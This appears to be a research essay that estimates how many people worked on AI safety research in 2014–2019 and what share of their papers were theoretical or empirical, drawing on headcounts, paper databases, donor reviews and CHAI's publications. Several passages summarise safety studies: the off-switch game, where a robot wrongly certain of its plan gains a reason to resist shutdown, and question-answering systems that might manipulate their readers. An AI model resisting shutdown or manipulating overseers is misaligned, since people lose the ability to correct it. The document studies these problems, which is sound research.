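Wiblin wrote in 2017 that fewer than 100 people in the world were working directly on AI safety, in an 80,000 Hours profile that covers strategy as well as technical research. Benjamin Todd, also of 80,000 Hours, later estimated that there were about 30 technical researchers in 2017, in a Twitter thread he said was off the top of his head.

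The forum discussion *How much funding and researchers were in AI and AI safety* contains the most useful count from the period. In September 2018, one participant counted 37 researchers with a safety focus, excluding MIRI's, and another 38 who worked on safety part time. Most of the 37 were concerned with AGI and were at PhD level or above. The participant offered to email the spreadsheet, which was also available in an 80,000 Hours Google group on AI safety. The thread itself gives totals but no names or research types.

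MIRI had seven fellows at the end of 2016 and added eight research staff in its later expansion, so it probably had between 8 and 15 researchers in September 2018. If the part-timers gave a quarter to half of their time, they add 10 to 19 FTEs, for a rough total of about 55 to 70 FTEs.

Another participant, with inside knowledge of CHAI, estimated that its Berkeley branch had the equivalent of 8 to 11 alignment researchers in 2018. An exact count was difficult because new PhD students arrived in August and some summer interns stayed on. The participant doubted that most outsiders knew how many interns CHAI took, and was not confident of being able to name everyone on OpenAI's safety team.

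Leech's counts for about 2019 vary widely depending on who is included. Since late 2018, 94 people had posted on the Alignment Forum, and as far as Leech knew, 37 of them worked on safety full time. (The match with the September 2018 figure is a coincidence.) An annual review of the field covered about 110 researchers who had published in 2019. The 80,000 Hours Google group had 400 members, nearly all of them junior. For 2020, a Vox article gave a figure of about 50 people working full time on technical safety.

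### Who gets counted

The largest number on Leech's list, 778, is the raw count from Issa Rice's AI Watch, a website that has tracked people and organisations in AI safety since October 2017. Leech warned that the count included many inactive people and people who worked on other catastrophic risks.

The total is so high because the website's rules for inclusion were broad. Rice looked for original public work on AI safety, but a couple of blog posts could be enough. He also added office managers and other general staff. If he could not tell who at an organisation worked on safety, he usually added everybody.

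Rice and his contributors gathered the data for AI Watch from archived staff pages, LinkedIn profiles and blog posts. Many positions had no start or end date, so a person who left the field in 2016 could look active in 2019. The database can also list someone twice under different forms of a name, although its maintainers had a check for this. On the other hand, Rice knew that interns and independent researchers were missing. 80,000 Hours used AI Watch in *Preventing an AI-related catastrophe* to estimate that about 300 people worked directly on the problem in 2022, with a 90% interval from 100 to 1,500.

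Students cause similar trouble. A reader compared one of Leech's counts of individual organisations with their staff pages and found large differences:

- Leech had 41 people at CHAI, but its entire staff was 24, including visiting fellows and assistants.
- Leech had 34 at FHI, where the reader counted four in the AI safety research group.
- Leech had 40 at MIRI, which listed nine research staff.

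Leech replied that the CHAI figure included PhD students and that for FHI he had assumed a programme for young scholars would grow, which it didn't. For MIRI, he had relied partly on people who told him it had many more researchers than its website showed. That is plausible, since MIRI kept most of its research private, though another reader thought 40 was still too many.

Including strategy and support staff can change a total even more. Wiblin says about half the staff of a research organisation do work other than research, such as management and communications. FHI grew from 5 to 16 staff between 2011 and 2015, but these included project managers and administrators, and most of its researchers did not work on technical safety.

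In a 2023 update of its own figures, 80,000 Hours estimated that about 400 people worked directly on AI risk, three quarters of them in technical research, and guessed that another 800 had supporting roles. The total is therefore about 300 if only technical researchers are counted, 400 if everyone working directly on the risk is counted, and 1,200 if supporting roles are included.

Academics are the hardest group to count. A professor with one FLI grant might count as one researcher, as a tenth of one, or not at all if only the grant-funded student is counted. Counting by topic adds much more uncertainty. Leech estimated that between 84,000 and 103,000 academic computer scientists worked on AI. If a thousandth of their time counted as safety research, that would add 84 to 103 FTEs, more than the whole estimate for September 2018.

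### Later reconstructions

McAleese counted about 300 technical researchers in 2022 and published a new list in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), which gives the founding year and current FTEs of about 70 technical organisations. McAleese estimated each organisation's staff from its team page, LinkedIn and its publications, and described the final numbers as intuitive guesses.

McAleese estimated the size of the field in earlier years by assuming that every organisation had always had its current number of staff. DeepMind, which had 30 safety researchers in 2025, is therefore counted as having 30 since its founding in 2010. A reader who had been around in 2015 remembered "at most 30 people" doing such research. McAleese agreed that the model's figure of about 50 was too high, and suggested that it might be more realistic to assume each organisation started with one person and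 grew steadily.

The next table applies both assumptions to the organisations on the list, with growth ending in 2025 or when the organisation closed.

| Year | Staff constant since founding | Steady growth from one person |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2014 | 56 | 22 |
| 2015 | 56 | 25 |
| 2016 | 108 | 34 |
| 2017 | 110 | 43 |
| 2018 | 134 | 53 |
| 2019 | 134 | 65 |

McAleese's 2022 analysis put the field at under 50 people in 2016, while the new one puts it at over 100. Most of the increase appears to come from a different assumption about growth. The table shows that the new list gives only 34 people for 2016 if growth was steady, which is close to what McAleese assumed in 2022. Another reader had suspected that each recount was finding people the last had missed.

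Assuming steady growth produces totals fairly close to the contemporary counts, but partly because the errors cancel out. The assumption puts DeepMind at about 13 researchers in 2016, when Farquhar counted three or four, and CHAI at three in 2018, when the insider counted at least eight. The list also dates David Krueger's 15-person group at Cambridge to 2016, although Krueger was still a PhD student when Wiblin consulted him for the 2017 profile. It omits most of the academics with FLI grants.

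The evidence supports an estimate of 50 to 100 FTEs in technical safety research in 2018 and 2019, probably in the lower half of that range. The constant-staff figure of 134 is too high for the reasons McAleese accepted. Totals above 100 are still reasonable if they include strategy researchers or count each part-time researcher as one person.

None of these later counts separates theory from experiments. MIRI's 8 to 15 people made up between an eighth and a quarter of the FTEs in September 2018. If all of MIRI's researchers were theorists, about two in five of the other researchers would also have had to be theorists for theory to reach half of the total. That is possible, but we can't tell from the counts without the researchers' names.

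## Counts of papers in databases, annual reviews and newsletters

Headcounts rarely show what kind of research people were doing. Papers are easier to classify, because a reader can judge from the abstract whether the main result rests on a proof or an experiment. Several people compiled lists of AI safety papers from these years, but none separated theory from experiments. The lists also omit some kinds of work more than others, which affects any estimate of the share of empirical work based on them.

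### The Riedel and Deibel database

Riedel and Deibel released their database in December 2020. They tried to make it complete only for formally written work from 2016 to 2020 by 17 organisations with at least some focus on safety, and found about 360 such items. Formal work includes journal articles, conference papers, preprints, white papers, books and theses, but not blog posts. The database also has about 570 other items, such as older papers and work from other organisations, but its coverage of these is much less complete.

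They give exact counts of technical work for 2019 and 2020, and show 2016 to 2018 only as bars on a chart:

| Technical items | 2019 | 2020 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Formal work from safety organisations | 73 | 50 |
| Formal work from all organisations | 92 | 82 |
| With web posts included | 125 | 161 |

Riedel and Deibel could not explain the drop from 73 to 50. Most of it was in conference papers, which might suggest the pandemic was the cause, but conference papers on strategy increased that year. Riedel and Deibel may also have missed recent papers that researchers had not yet reported to their organisations. The drop made them less confident in the whole data set, and they decided not to analyse how each organisation's output had changed over time.

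These counts use the year a preprint first appeared, or the year of publication if a journal or conference later accepted it. "Cheating Death in Damascus", a decision theory paper by researchers at FHI and MIRI, was online by 2017 but counts as a 2020 paper because a journal published it that year. This rule probably raises the empirical share for 2016–2019 a little, since machine-learning conferences tend to publish much faster than philosophy journals.

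Splitting the credit for joint papers doesn't change the total for the field, but an organisation's total depends on which papers the database links to it. Riedel and Deibel usually link a paper to an organisation if an author lists it as an affiliation or the paper acknowledges funding from it. BERI, the non-profit that supports CHAI, does not ask researchers to acknowledge its help, so its total is too low.

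Leaving out blog posts has a larger effect. The last row of the table presumably covers all organisations, in which case posts add 33 items in 2019. If half of the 92 formal papers were empirical and all 33 posts were conceptual, including the posts would lower the empirical share from 50% to 37%. MIRI's public output in 2018 was nearly all forum posts, so the formal count misses most of it. Adding the database's posts would not properly correct the count, because Riedel and Deibel describe their selection of posts as "very haphazard".

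The focus on safety organisations biases the count in the other direction. Google Brain is not one of the 17, so its papers are missing from the 73 unless someone at a listed organisation co-wrote them. In the comments on Riedel and Deibel's post, a researcher who had worked on verifying neural networks complained that the database also missed a lot of good work by PhD students. The database included a 2019 paper on making image classifiers more robust that had DeepMind co-authors, but left out a much more cited paper from the same year by the same first author, which had no DeepMind co-authors. It also left out two influential verification papers from another university group, but included DeepMind papers that built on that work.

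Riedel added the missing papers but expected to remove them at the next review, because people would probably have written them even without concern about advanced AI. Riedel would also have dropped most of the similar DeepMind papers. The empirical share in the published database therefore falls between what it would be with all of this work included and with none of it.

The critic also argued that judging motive could favour organisations with a reputation for safety. If MIRI had worked on verification and attracted little academic interest, its papers would probably have qualified. Riedel agreed that this was possible, because MIRI would have explained the connection to advanced AI in the paper, making it easier for a non-expert to see. University researchers working on the same problem often had no reason to mention the connection.

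In 2019, 19 formal papers came from outside the safety organisations. If half of the other 73 were empirical, adding these 19 would change the empirical share from 50% to as little as 40% (if all 19 were theory) or as much as 60% (if all were experiments). The effect could be larger, because Riedel and Deibel found outside papers mainly through the reference lists of review articles and know that they missed many.

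### Coding a small sample

*TAI safety research*, a data set on the website Hugging Face, contains 50 labelled items that appear to come from the same database. The *TAI safety research* labels mark 28 as safety research and 22 as something else. Of the 28, nine are technical items from 2016 to 2019:

| Author | Subject | Form | Code |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Everitt and Hutter | Removing an agent's incentive to tamper with its reward | Paper | Theoretical |
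| Oesterheld | Backup goals in case the main goal fails | Paper | Theoretical |
| Plisnier and colleagues | Letting a teacher override an agent as it learns | Paper | Empirical |
| Plonsky and colleagues | Predicting people's choices with machine learning | Paper | Empirical |
| Krakovna and colleagues | Penalising an agent for side effects | Paper | Mixed |
| Steinhardt | What goes wrong when a model of people is inaccurate | Post | Theoretical |
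| Wei Dai | A general scheme for people and AIs to build safer AIs | Post | Theoretical |
| Shah | Whether rational agents must pursue goals | Post | Theoretical |
| Shah | Defining the behaviour people want from an AI | Post | Theoretical |

The empirical share is 40–60% for the five papers and 22–33% with the four posts included. Krakovna and colleagues' paper is mixed because it compares ways of penalising side effects in small game worlds, but one could work out many of the bad incentives it describes without running experiments.

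We can learn almost nothing about the field from these percentages because they are based on so few items. Leaving out one paper, by Plonsky and colleagues, changes the range for formal papers from 40–60% to 25–50%. That paper reports an open tournament to predict how people make economic decisions, and it may be on the list mainly because Stuart Russell was a co-author.

Experimental work is hard to classify. The items labelled as something other than safety include a 2020 project by Chris Olah and colleagues to reverse-engineer a neural network, which many safety researchers would count as safety work. Two other papers from 2020 describe how a machine could learn what people want from human input, but only the one whose abstract discusses safety has the safety label. Requiring every abstract in the database to discuss safety would exclude a lot of borderline experimental work.

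Nobody seems to have published a count of theory and experiments for the full database, but doing one would not be very difficult:

1. Take every formal technical item that first appeared between 2016 and 2019, including papers that a journal published later.
2. Remove the authors' names and organisations.
3. Have two people code each item separately, reading the full paper when the abstract is unclear.
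4. Report the bounds for each year, with and without papers from outside the safety organisations.
5. Code the blog posts separately, because the selection is so uneven.

A random sample of 100 papers would have a sampling error of up to about ten percentage points either way. Coding every paper may be better, since the 73 papers from safety organisations in 2019 would take only a few days.

### The annual reviews for donors

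The reviewer who found MIRI's nondisclosure policy awkward published a long literature review every December from 2016 to 2021. To help donors decide where to give, the reviewer grouped papers by organisation and compared each organisation's output with its budget. The reviews also cover some blog posts and discuss the papers' findings, which the database does not.

The reviewer leaves out a lot of experimental work. In 2017 the reviewer welcomed about 95 papers on the kinds of problem that Amodei and colleagues had listed in "Concrete Problems", but discussed only one at any length. The reviewer also gave no credit to papers that make current systems safer without addressing the larger problems, because they might speed up the arrival of dangerous AI. The reviewer disclosed having been a summer fellow at MIRI and having friends at several of the organisations.

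The 2018 review covers MIRI and FHI in enough detail to classify their work. Of the nine items it discusses under FHI, four are technical, three are about strategy (including Dafoe's research agenda for AI governance), and two are about natural disasters and dangerous biology. The table also includes two papers with MIRI or FHI co-authors that the review discusses elsewhere.

| Organisation | Item | Code |
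| --- | --- | --- |
| MIRI | "Embedded Agency", on agents that are part of the world they reason about | Theoretical |
| MIRI | Yudkowsky's objections to Christiano's plan for supervising advanced AI | Theoretical |
| MIRI | A dialogue defending MIRI's indirect approach | Theoretical |
| MIRI | An illustrated explanation of results related to logical induction | Theoretical |
| MIRI (listed elsewhere) | Manheim and Garrabrant on how measures fail once people optimise for them | Theoretical |
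| FHI | Armstrong and O'Rourke on stopping agents from manipulating certain events | Theoretical |
| FHI | Armstrong and Mindermann on inferring preferences from irrational behaviour | Theoretical |
| FHI | Armstrong and O'Rourke on safer question-answering systems | Mixed |
| FHI | Schulze and Evans on learning when finding out the reward is costly | Empirical |
| FHI (listed elsewhere) | Evans and colleagues on predicting people's considered judgements | Empirical |

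Armstrong and Mindermann's paper and the one by Evans and colleagues are both about learning from people, but they use very different methods. Armstrong and Mindermann show that any behaviour fits many combinations of preferences and mistakes, and that choosing the simplest explanation does not solve this problem. Their paper is theoretical because this result follows from a formal model. Evans and colleagues collected people's answers to difficult questions after different amounts of thinking time, and tested whether machine learning could predict the slower answers from the quicker ones. Their paper is empirical because its findings depend on that test, in which the system did less well than they had hoped.

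A coder could reasonably classify Armstrong and O'Rourke's paper on question-answering systems as either theory or experiment. A system that is rewarded for its answers might learn to manipulate the people reading them. In one of the paper's designs, a machine sometimes checks an answer and erases it before anyone sees it, and the system's reward depends only on those erased answers. The system then gains nothing by manipulating a reader, provided it cannot also manipulate the checker. The argument for safety is theoretical, but the paper also includes a small simulation of how the restriction affects performance.

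The same review makes it possible to compare these results with the company laboratories. It discusses 14 technical items from OpenAI, DeepMind and Google Brain:

| Items in the 2018 review | Theoretical | Empirical | Mixed | Empirical share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MIRI, under its own heading | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| FHI, under its own heading | 2 | 1 | 1 | 25–50% |
| Both, including items listed elsewhere | 7 | 2 | 1 | 20–30% |
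| Both, formal papers only | 3 | 2 | 1 | 33–50% |
| The three companies | 4 | 5 | 5 | 36–71% |
| All five organisations | 11 | 7 | 6 | 29–54% |

Theory is clearly ahead in the combined count for MIRI and FHI only if the posts are included. Some coders would also exclude the dialogue and the illustrated explanation, because they explain earlier ideas more than they add new ones. Excluding them would change the combined range from 20–30% to 25–38%.

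The clearly empirical company work includes DeepMind's gridworlds paper and a collaboration that trained agents to play Atari games using demonstrations and human preferences. (The gridworlds paper is from late 2017, so a count by date would put it in a different year than this review does.) OpenAI's proposal to have two AI systems debate in front of a human judge is mixed because it combines a theoretical argument with a small image-recognition experiment. The theoretical items include DeepMind's research agenda and a Google Brain paper arguing that work on adversarial examples had focused on too narrow a kind of attack.

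This is a problem for the earlier spending estimates for 2019, which treated all the companies' safety spending as empirical. If their money were divided in the same proportions as these 14 items, the ranges would change as follows:

| Company safety spending in 2019 | All counted as empirical | Divided like the 2018 items |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $5m | 41–60% | 20–50% |
| $10m | 56–70% | 24–56% |

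Experiments would then no longer be ahead at both bounds, even if the companies had spent $10m. The lower figures probably understate spending on experiments, because training and testing systems takes computing and engineering that writing a research agenda does not. But some company researchers were clearly doing theory, so the original figures are too high unless the companies spent much more than these guesses.

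### The Alignment Newsletter and a review of 2019

In 2018 Rohin Shah, then a PhD student at CHAI, started the Alignment Newsletter, a weekly email summarising new research. It covered both papers and blog posts, so its readers would have seen much more of the informal literature than people who only followed conferences.

The newsletter sorted its summaries into topics such as agent foundations, learning human intent, preventing bad behaviour, interpretability and adversarial examples, and had further sections on strategy and general progress in AI. It covered far more than agent foundations, but its categories do not separate theory from experiments. An item under preventing bad behaviour could be Krakovna and colleagues' experiments on side effects or a purely conceptual post.

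Riedel and Deibel recommend the newsletter's spreadsheet of summaries. Someone could use it to count the items in each category and code a sample, but the direction of bias would depend on which sections they included. Counting general progress in AI would add many experiments that have little to do with safety, while counting only the alignment sections would give a lot of weight to short conceptual posts. Either way, a brief post would count as much as a large experimental project.

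The newsletter's author later reviewed the alignment work of 2019 and some of 2018, and estimated that there were around 500 articles to choose from. The review links to more than 300. Both figures are far higher than the 125 technical items for 2019 in Riedel and Deibel's database, although the review also includes forecasting, general AI progress and some older work. Much of the difference probably comes from blog posts.

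Any count based on this review would understate the empirical share. The review barely covers interpretability, adversarial examples, uncertainty estimation or the safety of autonomous systems, mainly because its author had not followed those subjects. It also favours work that offers conceptual insight, and omits or only briefly links to papers whose main achievement is a better score on some metric. An important experimental paper could therefore go undiscussed.

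The donor reviews covered some work on adversarial examples, including all three Google Brain items in 2018. They included so little of that literature that removing those three items from the five-organisation count would only change the result from 29–54% to 29–52%. Adding even a tenth of Carlini's list would make the same count overwhelmingly empirical.

The 2019 review favours conceptual work, but not agent foundations in particular. Its summary has only one sentence on decision theory, in which the author reports not having followed the subject closely. The review gives much more space to how AI systems might learn human values and how people might supervise systems more capable than themselves. Much of this work was conceptual, but researchers pursued it partly because they expected advanced AI to come from machine learning. Counting all the conceptual work as theory would be correct,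 but would not show that researchers were neglecting machine learning.

### Counting events and keywords

A genealogy of AI safety posted on the forum LessWrong in 2026 collects 323 events from 2005 to mid-2026, including new organisations, publications and grants, and sorts them by area of research. Foundations and strategy fall from 67% of events in 2005–2013 to 6% in 2024–2026, while technical safety rises to about 60%.

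These percentages are poor evidence about the balance between theory and experiments in 2014–2019. The foundations and strategy category combines agent foundations with forecasting and broad questions about humanity's future. It also includes work on learning human values, even when researchers do that work by training systems. Both choices would make the early field look more theoretical than it was.

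The early counts are also very small. The 67% for 2005–2013 is six of nine events. For 2013–2016, the genealogy has 27 events, excluding grants and other funding, and ten of them are in macrostrategy. Many of the events in both periods are the founding of an organisation, which gives little indication of how much research it went on to do.

According to the genealogy, its number of events reflects how much the project collected and may not reflect how much happened. It covers recent events in far more detail and relies more on retrospective accounts for the early history. Those accounts probably include new institutes and famous books more reliably than ordinary machine-learning experiments, so the share of empirical work in the early years is likely to be too low.

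The same project also searched for papers by keyword. Searching for "interpretability" found papers from across machine learning, and dropping it as a standalone search term cut the count for that area severalfold. Searching for "agent foundations" found almost nothing before 2024, because researchers had been doing the work for years before the phrase became common in papers. A keyword search for 2014–2019 would therefore miss much of MIRI's research and count many experiments unrelated to advanced AI.

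## Publications of the Center for Human-Compatible AI, 2016–2019

Every field-wide list of papers is incomplete, but the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) publishes a list of its own work since it opened. CHAI is useful to examine closely because all its money had to be treated as mixed in the funding estimates.

*Timeline of Center for Human-Compatible AI* (Timelines) dates CHAI's launch to August 2016, the month of its founding grant from Open Philanthropy. *Progress Report 2020* (Russell, 2020) lists nine faculty investigators, about 30 graduate students and postdocs, and five other staff as of September 2020. It gives no headcounts for earlier years, but attendance at CHAI's annual workshop rose from 30 in 2017 to 90 in 2019.

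The donor reviewer estimated CHAI's 2019 budget at around $3m, based on accounts that CHAI had shared. The earlier estimate for 2019 counted only Open Philanthropy's grants, which came to about $1.3m for CHAI and the non-profit that supports it. If the companies spent $5m on safety that year, adding the missing $1.7m as mixed work widens the range for the empirical share of technical spending from 41–60% to 37–64%.

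### What CHAI lists

CHAI's *Research* sorts publications by topic and year. The numbers for the period are:

| Topic | 2016 | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Value alignment and inverse reinforcement learning | 1 | 4 | 9 | 17 | 31 |
| Human-robot cooperation | 6 | 7 | 12 | 6 | 31 |
| Rational agency, multi-agent systems and bounded rationality | 4 | 9 | 13 | 23 | 49 |
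| Everything else | 0 | 5 | 13 | 27 | 45 |
| **All** | **11** | **25** | **47** | **73** | **156** |

Output grew more than sixfold, but much of it would not count as motivated by concern about advanced AI under any test. Joseph Halpern, of CHAI's Cornell branch, wrote or co-wrote 25 of the 156 items. Most of these are theory, on subjects such as causality, game theory and how networked computers elect a leader. Counting everything under CHAI's name would therefore add a lot of theory that has little to do with the dispute.

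The list also changed later. It now includes nine papers from 2018 and 2019 by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues that are not in the publication list Russell attached to his 2020 report. Most of them are experiments on the robustness of image classifiers, so someone who counted in 2020 would have found less experimental work for those years.

A smaller problem is that CHAI lists some papers under a later year than the one in which they first appeared. "The Off-Switch Game" appeared on 24 November 2016, but CHAI lists it under 2017, when a conference published it. A paper on price prediction in auctions is also listed under 2017, although a version was online in 2012, four years before CHAI existed.

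### A game between a person and a robot

"Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" (2016), by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, is the starting point for much of CHAI's safety research. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning assumes that the person it learns from is doing the task as well as they can. The paper instead models learning as a game in which a person and a robot both receive rewards according to the person's reward function. Only the person knows that function, so the robot has to learn it from what the person does.

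The paper proves that the person should often not do the task the way they would if they were alone. Suppose someone values a paperclip at 0.49 and a staple at 0.51. They can make two items themselves, after which the robot will make either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Working alone, they would make two staples. A robot that saw this would conclude that they preferred staples, perhaps strongly, and make 90 of them, worth 45.9. If they make one of each instead, they lose 0.02 at first, but the robot learns that they value both almost equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50.

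The paper also proves that finding the best pair of strategies reduces to a standard problem with a single decision-maker who cannot see everything. It includes a small simulation of a robot learning from demonstrations, but the two main results do not depend on it, so "theoretical" is the better code. A coder who gave the simulation more weight could reasonably choose "mixed".

### The off-switch

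"The Off-Switch Game", by Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Russell, is easier to code. A robot has a plan whose value to the person, U, it does not know. It can carry out the plan, switch itself off, or propose the plan and wait, giving the person a chance to switch it off. If the person knows U and always decides correctly, waiting is at least as good as either alternative:

E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

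The left side is the average result when the person allows only good plans, and the right side is the better of the results from acting at once or switching off.

For example, suppose the robot gives its plan a 60% chance of being worth 10 and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Acting at once is worth 2 on average, switching off is worth 0, and waiting for the person to decide is worth 6 if the person always decides correctly. If the person makes the wrong decision with probability e, waiting is worth 6 − 10e, so the robot should wait unless the person is wrong more than 40% of the time. A robot that was certain its plan was worth 10 would gain nothing by waiting, and would lose something if the person ever made mistakes.

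This addresses the problem that Soares and colleagues studied in 2015, and it is the same kind of research, since its conclusions all follow from the definition of the agent. Russell calls the result a partial solution. A robot with badly chosen starting assumptions could become wrongly convinced that it knows exactly what people want, which would give it a reason to resist.

### Treating a reward as evidence

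"Inverse Reward Design" (2017) is about designers who write down the wrong reward. It assumes that a designer had particular training environments in mind and chose a reward that works well there. The probability that the designer would write a given reward is proportional to

exp(βV),

where V is how well a robot following that reward would do in training, judged by what the designer really wants, and β measures how good the designer is at the job. The robot uses Bayes' rule to work backwards from the written reward to the rewards the designer might have meant.

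Suppose the training environments contain grass and dirt but no lava, and the designer never thinks about lava. Every possible value for lava is then equally consistent with the reward the designer wrote. A robot that took that reward literally might walk through lava in a new environment. With this method, the robot remains unsure about lava's value and goes around it, because it plans cautiously when unsure.

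Carroll (2018), in *Overview of current AI Alignment Approaches*, points out that the method needs a designer who can write a nearly ideal reward for at least the training environments, which may be impossible for a task like running an economy. The method also required so much computation that it was limited to simple grid worlds.

This paper should be coded as mixed because it relies on both a mathematical argument and simulations. The formula implies that the robot should be uncertain about lava, but the evidence that approximate versions of the method avoid side effects comes from simulations. Reading the full paper might settle on a single research type for a vague grant proposal, but it doesn't in this case.

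### Coding the safety papers

Russell describes what he considers CHAI's main outputs, leaving out the Cornell and Michigan branches. Seventeen of them are technical papers that CHAI dates to 2016–2019:

| Year | Subject | Code |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2016 | Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning | Theoretical |
| 2017 | The off-switch game | Theoretical |
| 2017 | When a robot should disobey | Mixed |
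| 2017 | Inverse reward design | Mixed |
| 2017 | Robots that expect people to teach them | Mixed |
| 2018 | A faster way to solve the cooperative game | Mixed |
| 2018 | Inverse reward design with questions to the designer | Mixed |
| 2018 | Inferring people's mistaken beliefs from their behaviour | Empirical |
| 2018 | Sharing a system between people with different beliefs | Theoretical |
| 2019 | Helping people who are still learning what they like | Mixed |
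| 2019 | Agents that play a cooking game with people | Empirical |
| 2019 | Learning people's biases from their behaviour | Empirical |
| 2019 | Mistaking an ordinary demonstration for teaching | Mixed |
| 2019 | Noticing goals that the robot had not considered | Mixed |
| 2019 | One formal model for many kinds of human feedback | Theoretical |
| 2019 | Cooperation between programs that can read each other's code | Theoretical |
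| 2019 | Inferring preferences from how people have left a room | Mixed |

The empirical share is 18% if mixed papers are excluded and 71% if they are included, since more than half the papers are mixed. But Russell's selection probably favours papers that introduced an idea over papers that tested one. CHAI lists 20 more papers under value alignment that he does not single out. Judging mostly by their titles and subjects, one is theoretical, two are mixed and 17 are empirical.

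Combining the two sets gives 37 papers:

| Year | Theoretical | Mixed | Empirical | Empirical share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2016 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| 2017 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 17–67% |
| 2018 | 1 | 2 | 8 | 73–91% |
| 2019 | 2 | 6 | 11 | 58–89% |
| **Total** | **6** | **11** | **20** | **54–84%** |

By this count, CHAI began with theory and was doing mostly experiments by 2018. The overall lead for experiments is uncertain because four of the empirical papers, including one on transferring skills between robots with different bodies, look more like general machine learning or psychology than safety work. Without those four, the range is 48–82%.

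The codes for the 37 papers also help estimate how much of Open Philanthropy's technical money outside OpenAI went to empirical work. Dividing the grants to CHAI and its supporting non-profit in the same proportions as the papers narrows the empirical share from 15–74% to 29–70%. Even if every mixed CHAI paper were counted as theory, theory would make up only 46% of the CHAI total. For theory to have received half of the technical money, more than a third of Open Philanthropy's other mixed money would then have to have gone to theory. These estimates are rough because universities and other funders also paid for many of the papers, and experiments may cost more than proofs.

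### The 2018 donor review

The donor reviewer described CHAI in 2018 as significantly more applied and more focused on machine learning than MIRI or FHI. The same review discusses nine CHAI research items, leaving aside the Alignment Newsletter, so one can check this against the reviewer's own selection:

- **Theoretical:** a comparison of alignment with incomplete contracts in economics, a series of posts on specifying values, and a post on how to tell whether something is an optimiser.
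- **Empirical:** inverse reinforcement learning on an Atari game, a method for inferring people's beliefs with a trial on 12 people, and a system that shares control with a human operator and overrides very bad actions.
- **Mixed:** inverse reward design with questions to the designer, a model of why agents might enforce silly rules, and a paper on copying a model by asking how its outputs change with its inputs.

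| Items in the 2018 review | Number | Empirical share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MIRI, under its own heading | 4 | 0% |
| FHI, under its own heading | 4 | 25–50% |
| CHAI | 9 | 33–67% |
| CHAI, formal papers only | 7 | 43–86% |
| The three companies | 14 | 36–71% |

The description is clearly right about MIRI. It is probably right about FHI too, but the ranges overlap and FHI has only four items. CHAI's range is almost the same as the companies', which is a little surprising for a centre whose best-known early papers are mathematical. Adding CHAI to the five organisations counted earlier changes their combined range from 29–54% to 30–58%.

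"Applied" does not quite mean "empirical", though. The paper on copying models contains both proofs and experiments about neural networks, so it is about machine learning however it is coded. CHAI could have been close to machine learning and still have done a lot of theory.

### One programme or two

Russell presents the theory and the experiments as parts of one programme. In CHAI's "new model" of AI, a machine tries to help people get what they want, is uncertain what that is, and treats their behaviour as evidence. The cooperative game is one formal version of this model. The off-switch result follows from the same uncertainty, and inverse reward design is a version of the game in which the evidence is a reward function someone has written.

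The experiments then relax the theory's assumptions. The person in the original game is perfectly rational, unlike real people. In the cooking game, agents trained only with copies of themselves did much worse with human partners, and training with a model of human play helped. Russell says that the first experiments with people confirmed they were more complicated than simple models allow, but that progress was still possible.

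Some of the experiments also addressed theory from elsewhere. The paper with the 12-person trial proposes a possible way around Armstrong and Mindermann's 2018 result on irrational behaviour. Its method first learns people's mistaken beliefs on tasks where their goals are known, then uses those beliefs to infer their goals on new tasks.

The idea that the center's four years of work followed one plan predates the 2020 report, although a director looking back has an obvious reason to describe the work that way. In December 2018 Carroll, who was at Berkeley and later led the cooking-game study, argued that all the approaches in the survey could be cast as versions of the cooperative game, including OpenAI and DeepMind's method of learning from comparisons between clips. A framework this general can describe experiments that did not depend on it, so fitting it is weak evidence that the theory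 led to the work. The evidence is better for inverse reward design and the cooking game, where several of the same people worked on both the theory and the tests.

Dividing CHAI's papers into theory and experiments describes the papers reasonably well but represents the center's priorities poorly. The 2016 game is a theory of ideal agents, but classifying it only as theory would miss that it gave CHAI's researchers something to test. Coding the whole programme as one unit would not help, because it would be classified as mixed.

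Not all of CHAI's theoretical work belonged to this programme, however. Its 2019 paper on cooperation between programs presents Andrew Critch's proof, which FLI's grant to MIRI had helped to fund. Critch developed the proof at MIRI and took it through peer review at CHAI. The paper is agent foundations research, whether it is credited to MIRI or CHAI.

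## Publication venues and citations

Some theoretical work went through peer review, including Critch's proof about cooperating programs, while several of the period's best-known safety papers, including experimental ones, are still listed as preprints. Agent foundations papers tended to appear where few machine-learning researchers would see them, which affected how often they were cited.

### Where the papers appeared

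In machine learning, the big annual conferences carry more prestige than most journals. They include NeurIPS (called NIPS until 2018), ICML and ICLR. IJCAI covers AI as a whole, and UAI specialises in reasoning under uncertainty.

Some theoretical safety work appeared at AI conferences. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Russell and colleagues, 2016), which describes a game between a person and a robot, was presented at NIPS, and *The Off-Switch Game* appeared at IJCAI the following year. But a paper by Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar, one of those reviewed in Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016), came from a 2015 conference on interactive theorem proving, which covers software for checking proofs.

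Some experimental work came out as preprints rather than through conferences, including *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic et al., 2017), which presented a set of test worlds, and *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Brown et al., 2019), which extended learning from human judgements to language models. ML Anthology's *Leike, Jan* page lists two experimental papers from 2018 and 2019 that appeared at major conferences.

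The table compares five theoretical papers, five empirical papers and "Concrete Problems". It omits citation counts because a fair comparison would need counts from the same index on two known dates.

| Paper | Subject | Code | Venue |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar | Reflective reasoning in proof software | Theoretical | Theorem-proving conference, 2015 |
| Garrabrant and colleagues | Logical induction | Theoretical | Preprint, 2016 |
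| Orseau and Armstrong | Safe interruptibility | Theoretical | UAI, 2016 |
| Hadfield-Menell and colleagues | Cooperative game | Theoretical | NIPS, 2016 |
| *The Off-Switch Game* | Letting people switch a robot off | Theoretical | IJCAI, 2017 |
| Amodei and colleagues | Concrete problems | Mixed | Preprint, 2016 |
| Christiano and colleagues | Learning from comparisons | Empirical | NIPS, 2017 |
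| Leike and colleagues | Gridworlds | Empirical | Preprint, 2017 |
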